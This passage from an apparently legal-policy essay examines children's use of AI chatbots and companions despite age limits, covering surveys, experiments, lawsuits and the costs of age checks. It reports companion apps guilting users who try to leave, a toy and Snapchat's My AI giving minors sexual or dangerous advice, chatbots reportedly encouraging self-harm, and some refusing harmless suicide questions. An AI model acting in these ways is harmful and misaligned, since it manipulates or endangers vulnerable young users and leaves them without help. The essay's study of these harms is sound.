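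## Do engaging features draw in excluded users, and do companies know?

Many children under 13 use chatbots whose terms exclude them. It is much harder to show that a chatbot's memory, affection or charming character attracted them, because children also want homework help or want to try what their friends are using. The legal views differ in how much proof of this they require, and most also depend on what the company knew.

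### How many young people use chatbots

In March 2026 a polling firm asked 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 whether they had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, compared with 71 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 and 77 per cent of those aged 16 or 17.

A later survey of 1,211 children produced a lower figure for the youngest group. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), just under half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, including 36 per cent of nine-year-olds. The figure may be lower because this survey was about free time, whereas 47 per cent of the AI users aged 9 to 12 in the March survey had used AI on a school device.

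Neither figure is a count of excluded users. ChatGPT's terms bar everyone under 13, but Google lets parents give younger children access to Gemini through supervised accounts, and some schools provide chatbots made for pupils. People can also use ChatGPT without signing up, so a ten-year-old may have neither seen the age limit nor lied about their age. But when the March survey asked children which AI tool they used most, 40 per cent named ChatGPT, far more than any other tool. A large share of the under-13s were probably breaking ChatGPT's terms.

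Chatbot use among Irish 8- to 12-year-olds also rose from 5 to 26 per cent in a year, according to a survey of more than 9,000 children reported in the Irish Examiner's *Sizable rise in children using AI chatbots*.

Permitted and excluded use are harder to tell apart among teenagers, because OpenAI requires them to have parental permission. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2025 Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* says that 64 per cent of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed had used a chatbot. That figure doesn't separate those who had parental permission from those who didn't.

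Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports the much-quoted figure that 72 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. Robb, one of the researchers, explains that the survey's examples included chatting about your day or getting a different perspective on a problem. A teenager can do both with ChatGPT, so 72 per cent is not the share who had used an app like Character.AI or Replika.

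### What children say they want

Children mostly describe ordinary uses. Among the AI users aged 9 to 12 in the March survey, 91 per cent had used AI for fun and 74 per cent for schoolwork. Fewer, 29 per cent, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The survey question covered AI of every kind, so "for fun" could mean making silly pictures. In Britain, Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) found that 11 per cent of AI users aged 8 to 17 had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

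The October survey provides the best evidence against the idea that engaging features attract children. Only 15 per cent of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen activity in the survey. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that children may treat a chatbot like a search engine, which people use without expecting to enjoy it.

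But averages can hide a smaller group that uses AI for different reasons. In the March survey, 45 per cent of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31 per cent of those who rarely or never felt lonely. Internet Matters found that 23 per cent of vulnerable British children who used chatbots did so because they had nobody else to talk to. A chatbot's friendly manner probably matters most to these children, who may also be most at risk.

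### How often children give a false age

There seem to be no good figures on how often children give chatbots a false age, but there are some for social media. Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024) describes a survey of 1,709 British social media users aged 8 to 17. All the platforms set a minimum age of at least 13, so almost every younger child with a profile had a false age on it. Ofcom estimates that 22 per cent of the children with a profile, and 17 per cent of those aged 8 to 12, had a profile age of 18 or over.

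Many of these children may never have claimed to be adults. If a girl says she is 13 so that she can join at eight, the platform will list her as 18 when she is 13 and give her access to adult material.

Estimates of how many children get past stricter checks vary widely. In Ofcom's 2026 report, 5 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got round age checks in the past year, and 16 per cent said they knew how to. In an Internet Matters survey of 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16, reported by Fortune (2026), nearly a third said they had got round checks. The surveys covered different ages, and children may disagree about whether typing a false birthday counts as getting round a check.

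Children also have reasons to understate underage use. Pollsters usually reach them through their parents, as SSRS (2026) did for Common Sense Media's March survey. A twelve-year-old may not want to admit that she lied about her age when her mother has passed her the survey.

British children commonly break age limits well before they use an AI companion. Ofcom found that 90 per cent of 8- to 12-year-olds used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more. YouTube permits some of this use through supervised accounts, but 52 per cent used WhatsApp and 45 per cent used TikTok. A company that relies on a typed birth date can therefore expect children to lie.

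### Friend-like and plain chatbots

In an experiment reported in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 read two short conversations about a pupil whose classmates had ignored his or her ideas for a group project. The advice was similar in both, but one chatbot talked like a friend, saying it cared and was "always here to listen to you, anytime". The other kept a neutral tone and pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings.

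Of the 253 who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67 per cent chose the friend-like chatbot and 14 per cent the plain one. They felt emotionally closer to the friend-like one (3.6 out of 5, against 2.8) and trusted it more. The difference in how helpful they found the two was not statistically significant. Among parents, who were choosing for their own children, 29 per cent preferred the plain version.

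Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. But their average anxiety score was close to the national norm, and the small group who preferred the plain chatbot was unusually calm, so the result doesn't show that friendly chatbots mainly attract troubled children.

This is the most direct evidence that a friendly style appeals to young people, but the study measured only their preferences. The adolescents read other people's conversations without chatting with either bot, and nobody had to decide whether to download an app or lie about their age. The plain version was also rather stiff, and Kim and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that was warm but didn't promise to be there "no matter what happens".

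The study's sample probably includes some excluded users. Of the adolescents, 58 per cent said they had used a companion app such as Character.AI, Replika or Chai, and the last two bar everyone under 18. But the researchers recruited families through an online research platform, so the figure may be too high for American children in general.

### When users try to leave

An engaging feature can also affect a child who came to the product for some other reason. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges it said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

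On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was highest on PolyBuzz, at 59 per cent, followed by Talkie (57), Replika (31), Character.AI (27) and Chai (14). The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so a company can evidently build a companion without such pressure.

The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They recruited 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined how the companion replied to the goodbye.

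| The companion's answer to "goodbye" | Average further messages from the user | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.6 | 98 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| It complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 |
| It says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 |

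People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Replies that hinted at one more thing made them curious, the other replies often made them angry, and some people stayed to be polite to the machine. The low enjoyment scores in the October survey are therefore less reassuring, because children might keep using a product they don't much like.

But the gains were small, averaging less than a minute and a half, and nobody knows whether they would add up over months. In a separate set of real conversations on three chatbots, only 12 to 23 per cent contained a goodbye, so these tactics often have no chance to work. An eleven-year-old would probably find it harder to ignore a companion that says it needs her, but De Freitas and colleagues included only adults in their experiment. They also didn't examine why people opened the app in the first place.

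### Grok's companions and a talking teddy bear

Sometimes a product's appeal to children is plain without an experiment. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. Ani is a flirtatious, anime-style young woman whose conversation becomes more sexual as the user's affection score rises. Rudi is a cartoon red panda who tells children's stories but also has a foul-mouthed mode. xAI's terms bar children under 13 and require a parent's permission for teenagers. Time magazine reported that Ani was available even in the app's kids mode.

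Ani alone would be weak evidence that xAI could foresee child users, since millions of adults like Japanese cartoons. Rudi is stronger evidence, because a company that writes bedtime stories for a red panda to tell presumably expects some children to hear them. xAI could say that it expected parents to be holding the phone. The case shows that the appeal to children was foreseeable, but there seem to be no public figures on how many children used either character.

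AI toys are made for children but often run on models whose terms exclude children. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a four-year-old told the bear her name, FoloToy was probably breaking the ban on sending young children's personal information to OpenAI.

In late 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear, and found that it would discuss sexual topics and explain where to find knives and matches. PIRG also found that some AI toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to go. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its policies, but only after an outside group had tested the bear. This shows that OpenAI could enforce its exclusion against a business once it had a reason to look.

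A teddy bear obviously attracts children. It is uncertain whether the model's developer knew about the bear, since a developer with many business customers may not have known.

### What companies know

A company may know that children use its product without knowing which accounts belong to them. Every large chatbot company must know by now that children use its product, because surveys showing this are public and newspapers report them.

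Companies also have evidence about individual accounts, and some now look for it. Anthropic, whose terms for Claude exclude everyone under 18, uses software to look for users who say in a conversation that they are minors, and closes the accounts it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI predicts a user's age using the age they declared, how long the account has existed, when they are active during the day and how they use the service over time.

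A company with an age-prediction system has a fallible estimate of the user's age for each account and must decide how sure to be before acting on it. If the system estimated a 70 per cent chance that a user was a child and the company still treated her as an adult, a jury might reasonably ask why.

The fullest evidence of what a company knew about excluded children comes from lawsuits against Meta. In a complaint unsealed in November 2023, 33 states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram since early 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. The states described emails about a 12-year-old whose mother had told Meta her daughter's age and asked it to remove the girl's four accounts. Employees concluded that colleagues had ignored the accounts partly because they "couldn't tell for sure the user was underage".

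At the Los Angeles trial that Meta lost in 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury an internal estimate that about 4 million under-13s were on Instagram in 2015, including roughly 30 per cent of all American 10- to 12-year-olds. Meta has answered that it removes underage users when it finds them, and that checking ages online is difficult for the whole industry. That is a fair point unless someone, such as the child's mother, has already reported the child to Meta.

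Less is publicly known about chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that gave examples of acceptable chatbot replies to children, including romantic ones. One example involved an eight-year-old, five years below Meta's minimum age. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the examples, which it called erroneous. The document shows that someone at Meta had considered how its chatbot should respond to a user excluded by its terms.

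Meta's papers do not show that OpenAI or Character Technologies has similar ones. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco may be able to find out whether OpenAI does, since the court can order the company to hand over internal documents.

### Coming for the feature or coming with everyone else

Pia, the twelve-year-old on the invented app Burrow, may have joined because she saw its cartoon fox and wanted it as a friend. Or she may have joined because half her class had, and only later come to like the fox. Surveys can't easily separate these explanations, because a popular feature helps make a product popular with everyone.

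An experiment could test whether engaging features draw in children. Burrow's owner could show some visitors to its download page the fox and others a plain text box, then compare how many in each group turned out to be children. To learn what keeps children there, it could switch off the fox's memory and pleas for a random half of users and see who stopped coming. Companies run tests like this all the time. It would be wrong to give children a risky feature just to measure its appeal, but taking one away is much easier to defend.

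Changes in the law may provide a rougher test. New York's restrictions on features such as flattery and memory take effect in January 2027, six months before most of California's new rules. If the number of children on companion apps falls in New York and holds steady in California, the features were probably part of the attraction. The features probably also mattered if teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI in November 2025 opened new accounts posing as adults to get it back, and mattered less if those teenagers moved to whatever app their friends chose next.

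It is plausible, on current evidence, that engaging features draw excluded children to AI companions, but the evidence that they draw children to general assistants is weak. Adam Raine's parents say he came to ChatGPT for schoolwork, and Charbel Habib says the same of his son. There is better evidence that these features deepen children's use once they have started, though much of it comes from adults.

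Most of the legal views don't need the stronger claim. Only the old allurement requirement would make Pia prove that the fox drew her in. The other rules depend on whether the company had reason to expect her. Under those rules, she still has to prove that the fox harmed her, but not what brought her to the app. Legislators don't need the claim either if their law applies to any service that children are likely to use.

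If engaging features draw in excluded users, this most weakens the view that written exclusions should limit a company's duties. People who hold that view can argue, with some reason, that a company did nothing to invite a child who ignored a clear age limit because her classmates did. That is much harder to argue if she came for a feature the company designed.

Whether engaging features attract children also affects what a company should do. If children come to Burrow for the fox, making the fox less engaging would keep many of them away without anyone checking their age. If they come because their friends are there, changing the fox might make the app safer but wouldn't keep them out.

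## Do young users understand the risk, and how serious is the harm?

Pia, the twelve-year-old on the invented app Burrow, knows that her cartoon fox is a computer program. If that means she understood the danger, she loses under the Restatement test, as Billy Byrum's mother did in the Texas tower case. She also loses if the danger did not include death or serious injury. Researchers have studied both points, though rarely with the children most at risk.

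### What children think they are talking to

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 who used chatbots built on language models. In eight of the studies, children saw the chatbot as a machine but also treated it like a person. A child might correctly explain that people had programmed it, then ask about its favourite colour or whether it felt happy. When a chatbot went silent, some children said it was tired, scared or dead. The reviewers think most of these children were willingly playing along, as people do with a puppet, and weren't confused about what was real.

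Children over about six could recognise a chatbot's reminders that it was an AI. The review found no evidence that younger children could, although only a fifth of the studies included children that young. Children also treated a penguin, an emu and a talking tree as social beings, so Burrow's owner couldn't rule out children befriending a cartoon fox.

It isn't clear that children grow out of this. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children thought a chatbot could think for itself about as well as a human could, but was less able to experience things, and older children answered much as younger ones did. In *The Minds That Matter*, however, older children were less willing than younger ones to be friends with a robot. Children of all ages were keener on a robot if it had some kind of mind, which suggests that a chatbot's claims to have thoughts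 and feelings make it more appealing to them.

*Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) found that many Chinese middle-school students regarded AI as objective and emotionless and deliberately avoided emotional subjects with it. But the students used chatbots mainly for schoolwork, where they trusted them highly. That use gave them little reason to find out how they would react to a chatbot that said it missed them.

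### Kurian's empathy gap

Cambridge researcher Nomisha Kurian argues that chatbots have an "empathy gap", meaning that they produce sympathetic language without necessarily understanding feelings, and may respond badly to a child who is upset or phrases things oddly. The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'* reports that she also found evidence that children are much more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as human and confide in it. One of her examples is Snapchat's My AI, which advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lose her virginity to a 31-year-old man.

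Kurian analysed reported incidents using research on child development. She didn't measure how many children misjudge chatbots, and the incidents involved older systems. Current models handle emotional conversation much better, which may protect children or make the remaining failures harder for them to notice.

Her idea is still useful because it identifies what a child would need to know. Pia already knows that the fox is artificial, but she may not know that its sympathetic replies are no evidence that it has understood her or that its advice about food is good.

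### Knowing it is artificial and knowing the risk

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, apparently by teenagers. Many posters knew the companion was artificial but still felt guilt or grief. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

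These posts can't show how common such feelings are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress and used a language model to guess which writers were aged 13 to 17. But a few genuine cases are enough to show that people can become attached to something they know isn't real.

A company could still rely on the *Timmons* ruling, because Billy's general knowledge of the danger was enough there, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone who knows that a wire is live has a reason to stay away from it, but Pia learns very little about the danger from a notice saying "this is an AI". Knowing that a friend is only a computer program is, if anything, a reason to feel safe.

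The company has a better argument against a teenager who recognises that she is dependent. The largest group of posts in the Reddit study included complaints about lost control, neglected schoolwork and too much screen time. Section 339 doesn't help a teenager who sees a danger and can't resist it. But a chatbot user may discover the risk of attachment only by becoming attached, whereas Billy knew about the electricity before he climbed. A court should therefore consider what the teenager understood when she signed up as well as when she was hurt.

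### Trials of chatbot use

By December 2025, about 1,200 people, including prominent psychiatrists, had signed an open letter blaming harm to children on how companies design chatbots. The letter, reproduced in Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025), calls the products "addiction by design". Randomised trials are the best way to test such a claim, because they assign people to different chatbots by chance. So far, trials have only partly supported it, and most participants have been adults.

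The largest study is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

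People who got the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people who got the colder versions, by about 6 points out of 100, and felt better understood, by about 10. They also found the chatbot 11 points more engaging at first, but that gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. So their attachment grew even as they enjoyed the chatbot less. Four weeks of conversation produced no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

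People became most attached to the moderately warm versions of the chatbot, and the very warm ones put them off. Letting the chatbot use a person's earlier conversations made no measurable difference to how engaging or likeable people found it. This is some evidence against treating memory as a dangerous feature, as some legislators do, but a month may be too short for memory to matter.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so those who grew lonelier during the study may have used it more as a result. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

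The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, did randomise whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot. People assigned to an emotionally expressive voice became slightly less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage disappeared with heavy use. So an engaging feature doesn't always make people more dependent.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another trial, in which participants either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

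There is also some evidence of benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, an AI tool designed to support mental health helped students feel calmer and more positive. The trial shows that a developer can improve people's well-being when it sets out to, but it is little evidence about the effects of a companion built for romance or role-play.

None of these trials resembles the cases in court. Adam Raine's parents say he was having more than 300 chats a day, while the average participant in Fang's trial spent about five minutes a day. No ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal thirteen-year-olds to a companion chatbot for five months, so there may never be a trial of the most relevant group.

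### Following users over time

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The indirect link between chatbot use and lower well-being, through less time with others, was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

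The best evidence in companies' favor is a study of 3,843 adolescents by Huang and colleagues, described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The link may exist mostly because unhappy teenagers turn to chatbots.

That would weaken the claim that chatbots are bad for adolescents in general. But it would also mean that anxious and depressed teenagers are overrepresented among a companion chatbot's most dependent young users, and a company that knows this has more reason to take care. An average across thousands of teenagers may also hide a few whom a chatbot made much worse.

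*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming survey of 3,466 American adolescents. Of these, 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13 per cent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often. These are self-reports, and some adolescents may have counted a clumsy reply or a villain's line in a role-play. The problem would still be serious if only a tenth of them were right. Nagata and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't show that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

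### Researchers posing as teenagers

Safety tests examine the product, not the user. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as three different adolescents: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a drug problem. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

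| What the chatbot did | Companions | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Showed empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised that the user needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The paediatricians thought the companions were both less warm and less safe than the other chatbots. Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18. The makers of those nine could object to a test with adolescents, whom they had excluded, but most of the replies probably would not have been good enough for a suicidal adult either. Only five of the 15 checked ages, and Brewster and colleagues counted asking for a date of birth as a check.

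*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research and reports that chatbots have become much better at responding when someone says outright that they want to die. They do worse when a user hints at it or reveals it gradually, as adolescents often do. Some also refuse even harmless questions about suicide, which could leave a worried teenager with no answer.

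Almost all these studies use messages written by adults, and most test a single reply. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young people over time to see whether chatbots raised or lowered their risk of suicide. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) found a similar gap when they reviewed 100 studies of AI and young people in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*. When researchers evaluated a safeguard at all, they often measured its technical performance without establishing whether it protected anyone.

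### Distress that emerges slowly

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a chatbot could put hints together. They scripted a 21-message conversation about everyday matters, such as what to cook or how to reply to a friend. In it, the user made five remarks that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The remarks either all came in the last message or were spread through the conversation. Three experienced mental health support workers had decided what a good response would be.

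Across more than 7,400 conversations with six models, four (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded well enough 26 to 59 per cent of the time when the remarks came together, but only 3 to 6 per cent of the time when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so 68 to 97 per cent and 59 to 87 per cent of the time, which shows that the task is possible.

The test didn't involve children, and the scattered remarks didn't amount to a crisis. Peart and colleagues describe an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that focused on suicide risk. In that study, three assistants intervened appropriately 87.5 per cent of the time when they received a user's messages in one prompt, but only half the time when the same messages arrived over five turns.

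These results matter for Pia, who started with homework and mentioned her weight months later. They also complicate the case against giving companions memory, because a companion that can't recall last week's conversation is less able to detect that a girl has been eating less since September.

### From an average to one child

Even good evidence that chatbots harm teenagers on average wouldn't prove that one had harmed Pia. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 depressed teenagers would go to hospital for self-harm in a given month, and heavy use of a companion chatbot raised the number to 30. The chatbot would have caused 10 of the 30 cases, but no one could tell from the figures which 10. The chance that it had caused any particular case would be one in three, and a civil court normally requires more than one in two.

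In cases about drugs and chemicals, some American courts have required plaintiffs who rely on statistics alone to show that the product more than doubles the risk of harm. A family suing over an AI companion would face the same test under that approach, but nobody has reliably measured how much companions raise the risk of suicide or serious self-harm, if they do.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction, by obscuring rare but serious harm. If nobody in a trial of 981 people comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of participants. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000, yet that harm would injure about 20 people on a service with two million young users.

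Families therefore need evidence about their own child, and chatbot records can supply an unusual amount of it. A worker who blames a chemical for his cancer may never learn how much he breathed in, but a chatbot company may have a timestamped copy of every message a child sent and received. Those messages could show whether a boy's despair came before or after his attachment to the chatbot, and whether, after the chatbot replied, he changed his mind about telling his mother.

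They can't show what would have happened otherwise. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a user's life with two alternatives, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed version. The second comparison usually matters more in a claim about defective design. Pia's family might say that a better-designed fox would have told her to talk to a doctor. The company could reply that she would have ignored it, and there is little evidence either way. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom had called the crisis lines the chatbots recommended.

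Causation should be easier to prove when a chatbot encouraged a child to do something than when it failed to stop her. If the fox praised Pia for skipping lunch and she then skipped dinner, a jury could reasonably conclude that the praise led her to do it.

A child's earlier illness makes causation harder to prove, but it isn't a complete defence. In California, a family has to show that the product was a substantial factor in the injury, not that it was the only one. A company that makes a depressed boy's condition worse can be liable even if a boy without depression would have been unharmed. OpenAI's point that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT is therefore relevant but doesn't settle the case. No jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a user's death.

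### Death or serious bodily harm

Most of the harm that researchers have measured, such as a little more sadness when a conversation ends or a little less time with friends, is not bodily injury and is well below the level section 339 requires. The deaths and hospital stays in the lawsuits are serious enough, but the evidence that chatbots caused them is mainly individual histories that no court has tested.

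The section, however, is concerned with the risk of serious harm, not how common such harm is. Few adolescents are suicidal at any given moment, but a companion that usually responds badly to suicidal adolescents exposes them to an obvious risk of death. The evidence for this danger is fairly good, while the evidence that affection or memory is dangerous in itself is much weaker. The comparison with a hidden danger on land therefore supports a duty to respond properly to a child in crisis far more strongly than a duty to make the companion less charming.

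A company facing a claim about attachment could reasonably argue that it had no reason to recognise a risk that researchers still dispute. That defence is weak against a claim about crisis responses, at least since Brewster and colleagues published their results in October 2025. One person held all 75 conversations in their study, so a company could test its own chatbot in the same way at very little cost.

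Neither the land rule nor ordinary negligence law does much about loneliness, lost sleep and dependence. Legislation is better suited to these harms, because a legislature can act on a product's average effect without working out which child it hurt. It could also decide that the average effect is too small to justify taking AI companions away from teenagers who value them.

Some young users clearly understand the risk. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one writer had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to confess their feelings to a crush. Another had used an app to manage a mental health problem and lost access because they were under 18. A third wanted companies to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users without shutting them out.

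## What would it cost to keep excluded users out or make the product safe for them?

A company is careless only when it skips a precaution that was worth taking. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, in which a precaution is worth taking if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent and L is how bad that injury would be. For example, a $10,000 latch that removes a 1-in-50 chance of a $1 million injury is worth buying, because it prevents an expected loss of $20,000.

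All the views about excluded users except the pure contract view weigh burden against risk in some form. Burrow, the invented companion app, bars under-18s but accepts whatever birth date they type. Keeping them out or making the app safe for them would cost the owner money, and adults may also lose time, privacy and features they enjoy.

### How age checks work

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie. Software reads the date of birth and compares the two faces. This gives an exact age, but people without documents can't use it.

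Face estimation needs only a selfie. Software trained on pictures of people of known ages estimates the user's age without identifying them. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, from a large Australian test of these products, distinguishes this from verification, which relies on a known date of birth. Many services add liveness detection, which tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera, not a photograph of someone older.

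Age estimates are least reliable near the age limit. The Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two or three years on either side, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Companies can allow for this by setting a challenge age, as British shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software this way. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best product in one round of these tests had a false positive rate of 1.7 per cent, give or take 1 percentage point. This is roughly the share of people aged about 17 whom it mistook for 25 or older. Keeping the rate this low means that most 20-year-olds have to prove their age some other way.

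A minimum age of 13 is harder to enforce. In the Australian trial, facial age estimation with a 13+ limit wrongly refused 22 per cent of 13-year-olds and 6 per cent of 15-year-olds, and few 13-year-olds have a driving licence they could use to appeal.

The errors may also be more common for some ethnic groups. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The trial's organisers had found no significant disparity between skin tones. Both findings could be true, since people with similar skin tones can have very different ancestry.

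A company can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI does this, and now says that the signals may include the general topics people discuss. Adults whom the system judges correctly don't have to do anything. But the system has to observe some behaviour first, so a child may use the product for days before the company has a useful estimate. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) expresses "serious doubts" about some of these systems and says that a few social media services may have missed large numbers of children. Ofcom wants services that rely on inference to protect everyone they haven't yet judged to be an adult.

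Phones and app stores can also send apps the age that a parent entered, as California will require. This method works only if the child uses her own device.

Anonymous credentials are the most private option. A bank or government office that already knows a woman's date of birth signs a digital statement that she is over 18. Her phone shows this to the app, which can check the signature without learning her name, and in the best designs the bank never finds out which app she used. Her son could still borrow the phone. One Click Group, a firm in the Australian trial, uses a face check to tie the credential to its owner, according to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*.

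These methods are now common. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services in Britain between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Face estimation was offered by 91 per cent of those services and photo identification by 84 per cent. Ofcom concluded that the direct costs were "not prohibitively high", although many pornography sites lost visitors and advertising revenue when they introduced checks.

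### A million users and a 12 per cent error rate

OpenAI has published no error rates for its age prediction. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point the system mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT every week, so if the rate applied to all of them, OpenAI would have treated about 12 million as adults.

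Suppose Burrow has a million users and its system makes the same mistake. Character.AI's ban on under-18s affected about 10 per cent of its users (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the same share of Burrow's users would be 100,000 minors. No comparable figure exists for adults whom OpenAI's system mistakes for minors, so the table assumes 5 per cent. The last column shows the same system on an app that attracts far fewer children.

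| | If 10% of users are minors | If 1% of users are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors among a million users | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Minors the system treats as adults | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Minors it catches | 88,000 | 8,800 |
| Adults it wrongly stops | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Adults stopped for each minor caught | 0.5 | 5.6 |

The system works equally well in both columns, but on the app with few children it inconveniences about eleven times as many adults for every child it catches. Age checks are therefore easiest to justify for products that attract the most children. If Burrow's cartoon fox brings in twelve-year-olds, it also weakens the company's complaint about the burden of checking ages.

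Burrow could instead ask everyone for a face scan with a challenge age of 25. At the 1.7 per cent error rate from NIST's test, about 1,700 of the 100,000 minors would pass, probably fewer, since most look younger than 17. But if 300,000 of the adults were under 25, nearly all of those 300,000 would need a second check.

Hand's formula can help compare these plans, although the inputs here are invented. Suppose that each year Burrow seriously injures one in every 100,000 minors who use it, and that a court values such an injury at $1 million. With 100,000 minors, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and a check that stopped 88 per cent of the minors would prevent $880,000 of it. Scanning all million users at 25 cents each would cost $250,000, well below that saving. But if each of the 900,000 adults would have paid a dollar to avoid the scan, the total burden is $1.15 million and the plan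 fails the test.

Burrow could do much better by predicting ages first and scanning only the 133,000 people it flags. If the scan made no mistakes, the company would stop the same 88,000 minors for about $33,000 in scans and $45,000 in lost adult privacy, plus the cost of the prediction.

The result still depends on a risk nobody has measured. If Burrow injured one minor in ten million, the cheaper plan would save less than $9,000 a year and wouldn't be worth its cost on these figures.

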